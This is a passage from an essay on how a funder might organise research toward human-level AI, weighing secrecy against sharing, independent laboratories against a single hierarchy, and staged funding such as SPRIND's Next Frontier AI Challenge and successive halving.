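*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models competition between firms that keep their failures secret. Two firms start work on the same risky project, which either leads to a valuable product or turns out to be a dead end. They can also switch to a safe project with a smaller prize. A firm that discovers the dead end switches without telling its rival, because it gains if the rival keeps wasting time on the risky project.

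This secrecy wastes money because the rival may keep working on a project that cannot succeed or abandon one that could. As months pass without news, the weaker firm starts to suspect that the other has found a dead end and quit, so it quits too, even if the project is sound.

Akcigit and Liu illustrated the costs with figures from the drug industry. They gave the risky project a 17% chance of being sound and a prize of $1.4 billion if it was, and they gave the safe project a prize of $87 million. With these figures, the weaker firm gives up on the risky project after 36 months without news.

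| For each successful risky drug | Firms keep failures secret | Firms share everything |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work on risky projects, both firms together | 14.9 | 11 |
| Research cost | $499 million | $382 million |

The total loss is 12% to 13% of the value the two firms would create if they shared everything, and most of it comes from work on known dead ends. The loss hardly depends on the size of the safe prize. Even if the safe project were worth only a dollar more than it cost, a firm would keep quiet to improve its chance of getting that dollar, and the loss would still be 12%.

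These figures come from a two-firm model that uses rough industry averages, so they don't measure the waste in any real industry, let alone in AI. But they suggest how much secrecy might reduce a funder's chance of success. With sharing, the firms spend 23% less on each risky drug. If hazard is proportional to money and secrecy wastes 23% of the budget, a 63% chance of success falls to about 53%. Dividing the money would be worthwhile only if the gain were larger than this loss.

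A funder can reduce the waste by making grants conditional on reporting failures. One precedent is the Bermuda Principles of 1996, an international agreement that required biologists to share their data on the human genome. According to Akcigit and Liu, scientists who refused got no grant money. Akcigit and Liu also designed a scheme for two firms that nobody can order to share. A third party collects payments from both firms and rewards whichever reports a dead end, though Akcigit and Liu don't claim this would be practical. Legg's parent organisation wouldn't need such a scheme, since it would own its teams or at least a large share of each.

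Their model assumes that a firm correctly recognizes dead ends. But in AI research, a good idea may fail because the researchers chose the wrong settings or tested it on too small a network. If a laboratory has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea, and everyone else believes its report, the field has the same chance of losing the idea. If a second laboratory tests the idea independently, the chance that both reject it is 9%. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) makes a related criticism of Kitcher and Strevens. Their case for the priority rule depends on findings being reliable, but the rule discourages scientists from checking them because it gives little credit for coming second.

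### When less communication helps

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes how medical researchers largely neglected a good idea for decades. They had disagreed over whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers stopped looking for them. A few carried on, and by 1984 two of them had strong evidence that bacteria were responsible.

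The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied such mistakes with computer models in 2007 and 2010. Each simulated scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods, using whichever looks better so far, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. A method produces new evidence only while somebody is using it, so if unlucky results lead everyone to abandon the better one, nobody discovers the mistake. Zollman found that groups with less communication were more likely to eventually agree on the better method, but took longer to get there.

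A simplified example shows why. Three laboratories each test a new approach that is in fact better than the usual one, and each test has an independent 30% chance of making it look worse. If the laboratories share their results and all follow the majority, two misleading tests are enough to make all three drop the approach, and the chance of this is 22%. If they don't share, each relies on its own test, so there is only a 3% chance that all three are misled and drop the approach.

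Laboratories that share their results reach agreement sooner. After one round of tests, there is a 78% chance that all three favour the better approach, compared with 34% if they keep their results to themselves. But even when they don't share, at least one laboratory is nearly always still working on the better approach and could persuade the others later.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that Zollman's result holds only for hard problems in small groups. The example has the same pattern.

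| Laboratories | Chance that a test misleads | All drop the better approach if they share | All drop it if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

With 21 laboratories, the majority result of their tests is seldom wrong, so sharing does little harm. The same is true of three laboratories with reliable tests. In both cases the funder would do better to encourage sharing, because it gives an answer sooner.

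The search for human-level AI looks more like the hard cases in the first two rows, because few laboratories can afford a serious attempt and a small experiment can make a good idea look useless. But cutting off all communication would create the same problem as in the five-step example, where laboratories that shared nothing were much less likely to succeed.

A funder can avoid most of this conflict by treating successes and failures differently. A laboratory can check a successful method by using it, so spreading the news quickly carries little risk. A failed experiment is weaker evidence, so the funder shouldn't make every team stop because one failed. Laboratories should still report their failures in enough detail for others to judge whether the test was fair. Independence helps because each team can then decide for itself whether to continue.

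Kitcher gives an example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks this benefited science, whether or not it was reasonable of them at the time.

### AI researchers with the same blind spots

AI systems that do research may have less independent judgement than the same number of people. All copies of a model have the same training, so they will probably overlook the same things. Trammell calls this "a severe limitation" of present systems. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

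Ten laboratories that all use the same model to generate ideas could produce less varied ideas than one laboratory that uses two different models. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model cannot think of the idea the project needs, however many copies run. Ten copies then have at most a 60% chance of finding it. Two models that each have an independent 40% chance of being unable to think of it could together reach 84%.

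Singer and Garzino Demo argue that breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied groups of AI agents than from a single very intelligent one. Varied groups search more widely and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, and some members can take risks while others check the evidence. The argument rests on studies of human scientists and on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who proved that on hard enough problems a varied group can be expected to do better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers.

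They describe three ways to make agents differ. The simplest is to add more randomness to what each copy writes. Another is to give copies different roles, so that one analyses a crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest is to use models with different training data or designs, which are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Singer and Garzino Demo say that giving one model different roles can bring the benefits of variety without a second model. But they also say that a model told to criticise its own work will usually miss whatever its training left out. This limits what roles can achieve, because a new role can change what a model pays attention to but can't supply knowledge it never had. A funder who wants independent judgement should therefore ask which models its laboratories use, as well as how many agents they run.

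They also favour keeping some groups of agents apart, because a cautious manager in a single hierarchy might reject a wild idea before anyone had developed it. They expect the extra cost of running varied groups to be manageable and often negligible. The results in *AgentRxiv* (2025) are less encouraging. Three automated laboratories worked in parallel and produced 40 papers each. They reached given levels of accuracy sooner than a single laboratory did, but they repeated some of each other's work and cost $279.60 in total, compared with $92 for the single one. Because the three spent about three times as much, the experiment doesn't show how they would have done on one laboratory's budget.

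AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers in some ways. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He also expects that they won't leave a leading laboratory to start a rival. This might speed up the laboratory's own work, but it would remove one way discoveries now reach other projects. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

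Trammell suggests measuring how much extra AI agents contribute to research by giving larger and larger groups of them the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. If adding copies of one model soon stopped helping but adding copies of a different model still helped, shared blind spots would be a likely explanation.

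## Whether one laboratory can pursue many approaches

A single large laboratory could in principle pursue as wide a variety of approaches as many separate projects, without their waste. It could give five departments five different approaches, let them share chips, and tell everyone which experiments had failed. The Manhattan Project pursued several approaches within a single organisation. But in most laboratories someone at the top decides which approaches to fund, and may reject the one that would have worked.

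### Who has to say yes

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examined how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes. They assumed that people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level of management approves it. In a polyarchy, several people or firms decide separately, and a project goes ahead if any of them approves it. A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects than a polyarchy, but accepts fewer bad ones.

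Suppose each decision-maker has a 30% chance of backing an unconventional idea that is right and a 10% chance of backing one that is wrong. If they judge independently, the chances that at least one of them tries each idea are as follows.

| Who has to approve | Right idea goes ahead | Wrong idea goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two managers | 9% | 1% |
| One director | 30% | 10% |
| At least two of five reviewers | 47% | 8% |
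| Any one of five | 83% | 41% |

Five independent laboratories match the last row. At least one of them tries the right idea 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a single laboratory with one director. But each has only a fifth of the money to spend on that idea. If laboratories that try the same idea all succeed or all fail, dividing the budget raises the overall chance of success when the right idea, with a fifth of the money, has more than 36% of the chance it would have with full funding. For example, an idea with a 60% chance on full funding would need at least a 22% chance on a fifth of it.

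Wrong ideas do less damage than the last column suggests. Each of the five directors is as selective as the single director, so on average the same share of the total budget goes to wrong ideas either way, although the five directors back different ones. The right idea also gets the same amount on average, but a single laboratory usually gives it nothing and occasionally gives it a lot, while five laboratories usually give it a little. Dividing the budget is therefore better only if the first money an idea receives produces most of the benefit.

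A single laboratory could also change its rule for approving ideas. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz studied how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given the cost of extra reviews. In the example, a laboratory that tries any idea that at least two of five reviewers support will try more right ideas and fewer wrong ones than a laboratory with one director. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient.

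The model is therefore an argument for independent judgement, which doesn't strictly require separate companies. But such judgement is hard to get within one company, because the same director hired all the reviewers and decides whether to promote them. If they all followed the director half the time and judged independently otherwise, the 83% in the last row would fall to 57%.

Separate laboratories aren't fully independent either. David Luan (2025), a former head of engineering at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that people in the field were "all trying relatively similar ideas". If the directors of five laboratories read the same papers and share the same doubts, they may all reject the same idea.

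### Differences in management

Laboratories with the same money and the same approach can progress at very different rates. A commenter on Forethought's essay about a single Western AGI project argued that speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, how to debug a training run and which research to prioritise, and that a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve much less than a well-run one. The commenter thought a single national project would probably be managed worse than the best of several competing companies, so merging the companies was more likely to slow progress than to speed it up.

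A co-author replied that the essay had already listed bureaucracy and reduced innovation as possible downsides of a merger. The co-author tentatively agreed that merging might slow things down, but hadn't thought deeply about how much more compute a central project would have, and might change their mind if it were a lot more.

Much depends on how much more productive the best managers are. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 30% chance of excellent leadership, which gets ten times as much out of each dollar as ordinary leadership, and nobody can tell in advance which laboratories have it. The funder has 100 to spend. The first column gives what human-level AI would cost a laboratory with ordinary leadership.

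| Cost under ordinary leadership | One laboratory with 100 | Five laboratories with 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 83% |
| 150 | 30% | 83% |
| 500 | 30% | 0% |

Dividing the money helps only in the middle row, where the task is too big for an ordinary laboratory with the whole budget but small enough for an excellent one with a fifth of it. If excellent leadership were only three times as productive as ordinary leadership, there would be no such row, because an excellent laboratory with a budget of 20 would do as much as an ordinary one with 60, and less than an ordinary one with the full 100. To justify five laboratories on these grounds alone, the funder has to believe that the best leaders get more than five times as much out of a dollar as ordinary ones.

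Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has claimed a difference that large. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said the company's early pitch to investors was that it could do for $100 million what would cost others $1 billion. Because this was a sales pitch, the figure is not a measurement. Anthropic later competed with much richer companies, which suggests it had some advantage, but not necessarily a tenfold one.

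Investors couldn't check the claim when they invested. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and one of Anthropic's first backers, told Big Technology (*The Making of Dario Amodei*, 2025) that at that stage "you have essentially no data", so he chose based on the people. He expected an interesting research laboratory that would stay very small. If a backer with his experience can't foresee what a laboratory will become, a funder has some reason to back more than one laboratory.

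Management can also get worse after a laboratory is funded. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people have the power to appoint them, because a very capable or very incapable leader with that power affects the quality of appointments everywhere. They point out in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* that choosing successors is a central task of any leader, so one bad appointment can lead to others. A funder with a single laboratory faces this risk for as long as the programme lasts.

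One early AI laboratory did fall apart in this way. In 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu gave the researcher Andrew Ng $100 million to build an AI team, which Amodei joined. According to Big Technology, the team found that its speech-recognition systems improved smoothly with more data, more computing power and larger models. This was an early form of the scaling laws the industry now relies on. Then people at Baidu fought over control of the technology, powerful figures in China interfered, and the researchers left. Amodei went to Google and then to OpenAI, where he led the work on GPT-3. The finding was not lost when the team broke up, partly because other laboratories were there to hire the people who had made it.

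### Google Brain's market and OpenAI's bet

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI used it to build GPT-3, the first language model that could do a wide range of tasks well. Luan ran engineering at OpenAI while it was developing GPT-2 and starting on GPT-3. He later led Google's work on large language models and helped run Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI laboratories.

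In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan says Brain shared out its chips through a "Brain Credit Marketplace". Researchers received credits to spend on computing time, whose price depended on demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work.

This system was close to a polyarchy for small experiments, because researchers could spend their own credits on ideas that nobody else believed in. But it was stricter than most hierarchies for very large experiments. If 20 colleagues each had a 90% chance of agreeing and decided independently, all 20 would agree only 12% of the time. So Brain could pursue many approaches, but it had great trouble scaling any of them up.

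Big Technology reports that OpenAI, by contrast, gave the GPT-3 project 50% to 60% of its computing power to train a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Luan compares leading research to allocating a portfolio. He says he had to gather people around a few good ideas, move resources to the ones that worked, and disband the other groups. He says nobody at Google did this during his time there.

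While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan worried every day that Google would finish first. Google had more computing power, and Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had already said publicly that he wanted to build a trillion-parameter model. Luan thinks that if Google had given Shazeer half its AI chips, "they would have destroyed us".

That is one man's guess about something that didn't happen, but people on Google's side describe the problem similarly. Jeff Dean, who oversaw Brain, recalls in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that he wrote a half-page memo calling it silly to split up the company's ideas and computing power. Google hasn't published the memo. In the same conversation, Shazeer says one unified team is much better than five small ones. Dean was also helping to steer a series of large language models called PaLM, and Luan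 says Google's team was "fighting valiantly" for the resources to build bigger ones. These accounts don't support Big Technology's remark that Google "mostly sat on" the transformer.

One laboratory can try several approaches and then choose between them, as OpenAI did. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that when the first GPT appeared, it was "one among many things" that researchers were trying. Others included robotics and systems that learned to play complex video games, such as OpenAI's for Dota 2. OpenAI's leaders ended up backing the approach that worked, so the company is a partial counterexample to the worry about a single director.

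But this is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. OpenAI was also putting a lot of effort into Dota when Luan arrived. He now thinks reinforcement learning from scratch, the method behind the Dota system, is a "pretty terrible way" to reach AGI quickly, because the system has to rediscover everything people already know. If OpenAI had put 60% of its computing power into that method instead, it would have been just as focused and might have achieved little.

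OpenAI could risk concentrating its research because it wasn't the only laboratory. If it had chosen badly, Brain and DeepMind, Google's other main AI laboratory, would still have been working on other things. OpenAI also needed the transformer, which came from Brain. Luan describes the years from 2012 to 2017 as a time when "you and your three best friends" could write a paper that changed the world. Brain suited that kind of work, and its market for chips let small groups continue it. Nobody knows whether the transformer would have appeared in a laboratory run like OpenAI, but a funder who had owned only OpenAI would have depended on research that someone else funded.

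A funder can therefore get both focus and variety by backing laboratories whose leaders disagree and letting each put most of its money into one approach. A single laboratory that tries to get both has to keep funding approaches its leaders think are worse, and giving them chips that the leaders' favourite project could use.

### Merging two laboratories, and splitting them again

In April 2023, after ChatGPT had put Google under pressure, the company merged Brain and DeepMind into "one focused team". Demis Hassabis, the new unit's chief executive, told staff in a message that it needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify its decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

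The merger probably reduced the variety of Google's research less than the change from two laboratories to one suggests. Both had been building large language models, so Google was paying two organisations to pursue much the same approach. They did differ in how they worked. 94040's *Google* cites a WIRED article in which a former senior engineer says that Dean "let people do their thing" at Brain, while DeepMind "felt like an army". Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's technology chief, told The Transcript Desk that AI research used to be mainly exploration but that building a large model now took a focused operation. If he is right, the merger made sense for scaling up the transformer, but it may have made Google less likely to find an architecture to replace it.

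The results are hard to judge. According to *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), Hassabis said that combining Brain's computing power with DeepMind's research culture had sped up the work. Four months later he gave up day-to-day management. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's next flagship model was late and that several senior researchers had left. Of the four people who had praised the unified team in The Transcript Desk's conversation, only Kavukcuoglu was staying. Nobody knows how two separate laboratories would have done over the same three years.

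The departures suggest another limit on what one laboratory can contain, since people who disagree with its leaders can leave even if it funds their work. Amodei's group had more than half of OpenAI's computing power for GPT-3, but left in December 2020 to found Anthropic. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group had believed in scaling more strongly than most people at OpenAI, but had also thought that scaling wasn't enough. In an interview with Big Technology, he put more weight on whether he could trust the company's leaders, and on decisions he didn't control, such as when to release models. His colleague Jack Clark said that they had spent half their time trying to convince other people of their views. Research funding alone wouldn't have settled that dispute, whereas founding a separate company meant the group no longer had to spend that time persuading colleagues.

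Dean left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan reports that Dean wanted the freedom to make decisions that weren't purely in a public company's financial interest. Google says in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that it will be a founding investor, supply cloud computing and work with Dean's team on shared research software.

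This is close to what Legg proposed in 2009, a parent organisation with stakes in teams that make their own research decisions. It could give a funder independent judgement and some of the benefits of sharing chips and knowledge. But the teams stay independent only as long as the parent allows it. Google had owned DeepMind for years before it decided it could no longer support two separate laboratories.

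## Starting many projects and dropping most of them

A parent organisation can also plan from the start to close most of its teams. It gives a small sum to each of many projects, reviews their results, and spends most of the budget on the few that look best. This is called staged funding. Legg's proposal to drop teams that made no progress was a version of it. DuPont's search for nylon worked similarly. According to Scherer, its chemists made 81 compounds in 1934 and took five into further experiments.

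Staged funding lets a funder try many approaches and still pay for a large project. But the funder can't recover the money it gave to the rejected teams, and the plan works only if the funder can tell good projects from bad ones with a cheap early review.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson explained the idea in 1961 with an example, which Scherer retells. An air force wants one new fighter and has several possible designs. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. A design has a 0.4 probability of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build any number of prototypes, but it finishes only one design, and it picks a good one if it has found any.

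With one prototype, the expected cost and time are:

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million

20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months

With two prototypes at once, the chance that both are poor is only 0.36:

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million

20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8 months

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million later, because the air force is less likely to end up with a poor design. So two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one. A third saves only another $7.2 million, so it raises the expected cost, though it also saves time. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the air force $1 million, which made three prototypes the best choice.

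Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one at a time. The air force could build one prototype, finish that design if it is good, and start on another if it is poor. If it tries up to three designs this way and finishes the third regardless of its test result, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
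|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The last two plans have the same 78% chance of finding a good design. Building the prototypes at the same time costs the air force $10.4 million more and saves 19 months, or about $540,000 for each month saved.

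Suppose an AI funder has a fixed budget of $80 million and a deadline of 40 months, and the other figures are Nelson's. Choosing one design at the start and paying for it to the end would give the funder a 40% chance of success. Building three prototypes at once would raise the chance to 78% and still leave the $50 million needed to finish a good design. A fourth prototype would leave too little to finish anything. Trying designs one after another wouldn't help, because the second test would end just as time ran out. With 80 months, the funder could try up to three designs in turn and have the same 78% chance, often with money left over.

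These figures assume that the test is never wrong. If it were right only 80% of the time, three prototypes would give a 62% chance, still much better than 40%. If it were no better than a coin toss, the chance would fall back to 40% and the funder would have wasted $20 million on extra prototypes.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) gave three conditions that favour parallel projects: a large technical advance, considerable uncertainty about which approach is best, and a prototype that is cheap compared with the whole system. Human-level AI clearly meets the first condition, and probably the second. Whether it meets the third depends on how much a funder can learn about an approach without paying for a very large training run.

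Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, makes a similar point using about fifty case studies of military projects. If a developer has to spend the full $100 million to find out whether a design is any good, it may as well pick the design that looks best at the start. Starting several is worthwhile only if the developer can learn much more about their prospects early and at modest cost. Klein's cases show that first guesses can be poor. Of six fighter aircraft, only one ended up with the technology and role its planners had intended.

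But Klein's cases also show that an early test can miss the most expensive problems. In ten of twelve radar programmes, developers spent several times as much after the first full test as they had before it. Much of the later work went into making the radar reliable. A funder who compared those radars at the first test would have spent relatively little to do so, but wouldn't have known which would be hardest to finish.

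### How many to start at once

A funder can start projects in batches instead of starting them all immediately or trying them one at a time. Scherer considered 60 projects, each with a 5% chance of success, which together give a 95% chance of at least one success. He calculated that the cheapest way to spread them over six periods is to start 6 in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping after any period that brings a success.

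The schedule starts small because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary. On average, the funder pays for about 23 of the 60 projects. The exact number in each period makes little difference, since funding ten in every period would bring the average to about 24.

This saving doesn't help a funder who cares only about success by the deadline and has nothing else to spend the money on. Starting all 60 projects at once gives the same 95% chance of success, and success would come sooner. Waiting improves that funder's chance only if lessons from the early projects make the later ones better. Scherer also counts such learning as an argument for running projects in series.

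A funder who can increase the budget after a bad first round gains more. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 1% chance of success, and the funder plans as many as the expected benefits justify. With a single round, it runs 108 projects and has a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. With two rounds, it will run up to 174, because it may not need the second half, and its chance rises to 83%. Four rounds raise the limit to 264 and the chance to 93%, but nearly double the average time. Most of the gain in profit comes from adding the second round.

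### Ten teams, then six, then three

SPRIND is using staged funding to create new AI laboratories. Its Next Frontier AI Challenge started in July 2026 with ten teams and will end with no more than three. The sums below are the most each team can receive.

| Stage | Teams | For each team | Total | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million | February 2027 |
| 2 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million | October 2027 |
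| 3 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | July 2028 |

The total is about €125 million. Each team that reaches the end gets €26.5 million. The seven that SPRIND will drop get €45 million between them, a little over a third of the total.

SPRIND aims to create at least three European laboratories that can compete with those in the United States and China. It is looking for approaches that could go far beyond today's systems, though it doesn't mention human-level AI as a goal. Its slides for applicants, *NEXT FRONTIER AI CHALLENGE* (2026), rule out copies of existing models, small gains in efficiency, and projects whose main idea is to use more computing power.

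Three of the ten teams are German, two are British, two French, two Swiss and one Italian. SPRIND's *1st stage of the Challenge* names eight of them, including Weight Space Labs, Feyer and Aionic Labs. The other two are working in secret. Besides the world models and continually learning systems already described, the teams' projects include systems that automate scientific discovery and algorithms that invent industrial hardware.

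Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the competition and sits on its jury, said of AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence that "three bets aren't enough to win", and that Europe needs thirty. Funding thirty such laboratories would take tens of billions of euros, so he is arguing for a bigger budget. Dividing SPRIND's €125 million among thirty teams would give each about €4 million.

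### How good the jury has to be

Suppose exactly one of the ten teams has the right approach. A jury choosing at random would keep that team through both cuts 30% of the time, while a jury with a 90% chance of keeping it at each cut would do so 81% of the time. SPRIND could instead drop nobody and give every team about €12.5 million. The right team would then be sure of funding, but would get less than half of what a finalist gets.

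Which plan is better depends on how much money the right approach needs. The table shows the chance that the right team gets enough.

| The right approach needs | €12.5 million for every team | Random jury | Jury right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| €10 million | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| €12 million | 100% | 30% | 81% |
| €20 million | 0% | 30% | 81% |
| €40 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |

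If the approach needs €20 million, even a jury that picks projects at random is better than equal shares, because it gives some project enough money. If the approach needs €10 million, dropping projects can only do harm.

A funder who doesn't know the cost can compare how much the right team receives on average. A random jury gives it about €12.5 million, the same as equal shares, and the 90% jury gives it €22.8 million. If the chance of success rises in proportion to money, any jury that is better than random therefore improves on equal shares. If it rises with the square root of money, a random jury lowers the right team's chance by about 8% compared with equal shares, while the 90% jury raises it by about 32%.

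After the competition, SPRIND plans to help each of the three winners raise about €1 billion. If it succeeds, the competition will have cost only 4% of the total money involved, which is little for a test of ten approaches. But the 81% then becomes the chance that the right team is among the three that get about €1 billion each.

Nobody knows how accurate SPRIND's jury is. By the first cut, teams have had seven months to produce early technical evidence, such as a paper, and some sign that their approach might improve with scale. They don't have to confirm that improvement until the second stage, so the jury may drop four teams before anyone has properly tested the main claim. According to SPRIND's *Meet the jury*, jurors ask whether a team could shift the global frontier if it did well and then received a lot of money. Jurors have to forecast the answer because no team can demonstrate it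 yet.

The jury also looks for milestones that have little to do with whether an approach is right, including talks with companies' research departments and, by the end, a set of documents ready for large investors. Otterbach told SPRIND that a real breakthrough would be three teams on a credible path to raising about €1 billion each. These criteria make sense for an agency that wants to build companies, but a funder who only wanted human-level AI might drop a team with the right approach because its founders were bad at selling it.

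According to SPRIND's *NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026), the jurors both advise and judge the teams. Advising should help the jurors understand the work, but it also gives teams a reason to do what the jurors would do, which could make the ten approaches less varied.

A funder who wants somebody to succeed loses less from dropping the right team if another investor picks it up. Teams funded by SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, own their results. SPRIND takes no shares in them and encourages them to look for private investors at every stage.

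### Successive halving

AI researchers face the same problem when they choose the hyperparameters for a training run. They may have hundreds of combinations of settings to compare and too little computing time to train a network fully with each. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) recommends an algorithm called successive halving, which other researchers had designed for a related problem. It splits the budget equally between rounds. In each round it trains all the remaining candidates for the same time, then drops the worse half. The rounds continue until only one candidate is left.

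With 16 candidates and 64 hours of computing time, a researcher can run four rounds of 16 hours. All 16 candidates get one hour each, the best eight get another two each, the best four get another four each, and the last two get another eight each. The winner gets 15 hours of training in total, compared with the four it would get if the researcher divided the time equally.

Some versions keep a third of the candidates in each round instead of half, as *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2021) explains. SPRIND's competition is fairly close to the standard version. It goes from ten teams to six and then to three, and its last two stages cost almost the same, though the first is cheaper. It stops at three because SPRIND wants three laboratories.

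Successive halving saves time because most bad candidates are easy to spot. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates. One is nearly as good as the best, and it takes 1,000 steps of training to tell them apart. The rest are so much worse that 10 steps are enough. By Jamieson and Talwalkar's formulas, successive halving is sure to find the best candidate with about 245,000 steps. Giving every candidate equal training could take 1,024,000, because each would have to train for as long as the hardest comparison takes. In their experiments on real problems, successive halving typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than the usual methods.

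Successive halving has a much smaller advantage when there are few candidates. With ten, the same formulas give about 8,700 steps for successive halving and 10,000 for equal shares. A funder choosing among ten teams therefore shouldn't expect the savings that programmers get when they compare hundreds of settings.

Successive halving can also drop the best candidate if it starts slowly. Jamieson and Talwalkar assume that each candidate's error eventually settles at some level, but nobody knows how long that takes, so nobody can be certain that a candidate wouldn't have won, however bad it looks. In the example with 16 candidates, a setting that needed two hours to produce good results could be dropped after one, whereas equal shares would have given it four.

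### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Slow starters are common enough in AI research to be a problem. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimizers, the rules that a training program uses to adjust a network. The ranking of two optimizers could change late in a run, when the program starts making smaller adjustments. Muon was best in shorter runs, but Soap and Kron did better when the networks trained on eight times the standard amount of data.

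Evaluating a long training run partway through can also underestimate it. *EvoLM* (2025) compared language models planned to finish training after 20 billion or 40 billion tokens (pieces of text) with models taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The models from the unfinished run did consistently worse. Similarly, a team halfway through an ambitious plan may look worse at a review than a team that planned to finish by then.

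Early results can also make a new idea look better than it is. The inventors of several optimizers claimed that their methods trained networks twice as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that tuning a single setting could make a commonly used version of AdamW twice as fast too. Compared with a well-tuned version, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast for networks with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for networks with 1.2 billion. A jury that sees a new method beat an old one should therefore ask how much effort the team put into making the old one work.

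Still, the new optimizers stayed ahead of AdamW in the larger networks, though their lead shrank. A funder deciding which projects to drop only needs to rank them correctly, and small experiments are better at predicting rankings than the size of an advantage. *DataDecide* (2025) tested this with 25 sets of training data. When two sets were compared, the one that was better for a network with 150 million parameters was also better for a network with 1 billion about 80% of the time. None of eight more elaborate forecasting methods gave better decisions for the same computing power.

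Imperfect early results could be enough for a competition like SPRIND's, because each cut keeps several teams. Suppose early results put the right team ahead of any given rival 80% of the time, and that errors in these comparisons are independent. The right team would come first of ten only 13% of the time, but it would be in the top six more than 99% of the time. With fresh evidence at the second cut, it would reach the last three 94% of the time.

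Small experiments don't help identify the right approach if it looks bad in them for a systematic reason, because it then loses to all its rivals. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some tests, language models do no better than guessing until they are trained with a great deal of computing power. If an approach's main benefit is such an ability, a small experiment won't show it.

A jury also has to extrapolate much further than in *DataDecide*, where the large network was less than seven times the size of the small one. If a SPRIND team spent half its first €3 million on renting H100s at about $3 an hour, it could run roughly a hundred chips for seven months. Even if the team used all that time for a single training run, Grok 4's run would have taken nearly 700 times as much compute. Compute grows with the square of a network's size when data grows in step with it, so the team would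 have to predict the behaviour of a network about 26 times larger than its own, beyond the tenfold range in which Lourie and colleagues could trust their predictions.

Lourie and colleagues recommend comparing designs near the sizes researchers have tested and looking at other signs, such as whether a design becomes easier to tune as it grows. They warn against choosing a design only because it has the lowest predicted error at a size far beyond those tested. A funder could therefore ask each team for results at several sizes rather than one impressive demonstration. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) adds that training length should vary too, since a short run can mislead even if the small network is a faithful scaled-down version of the large one.

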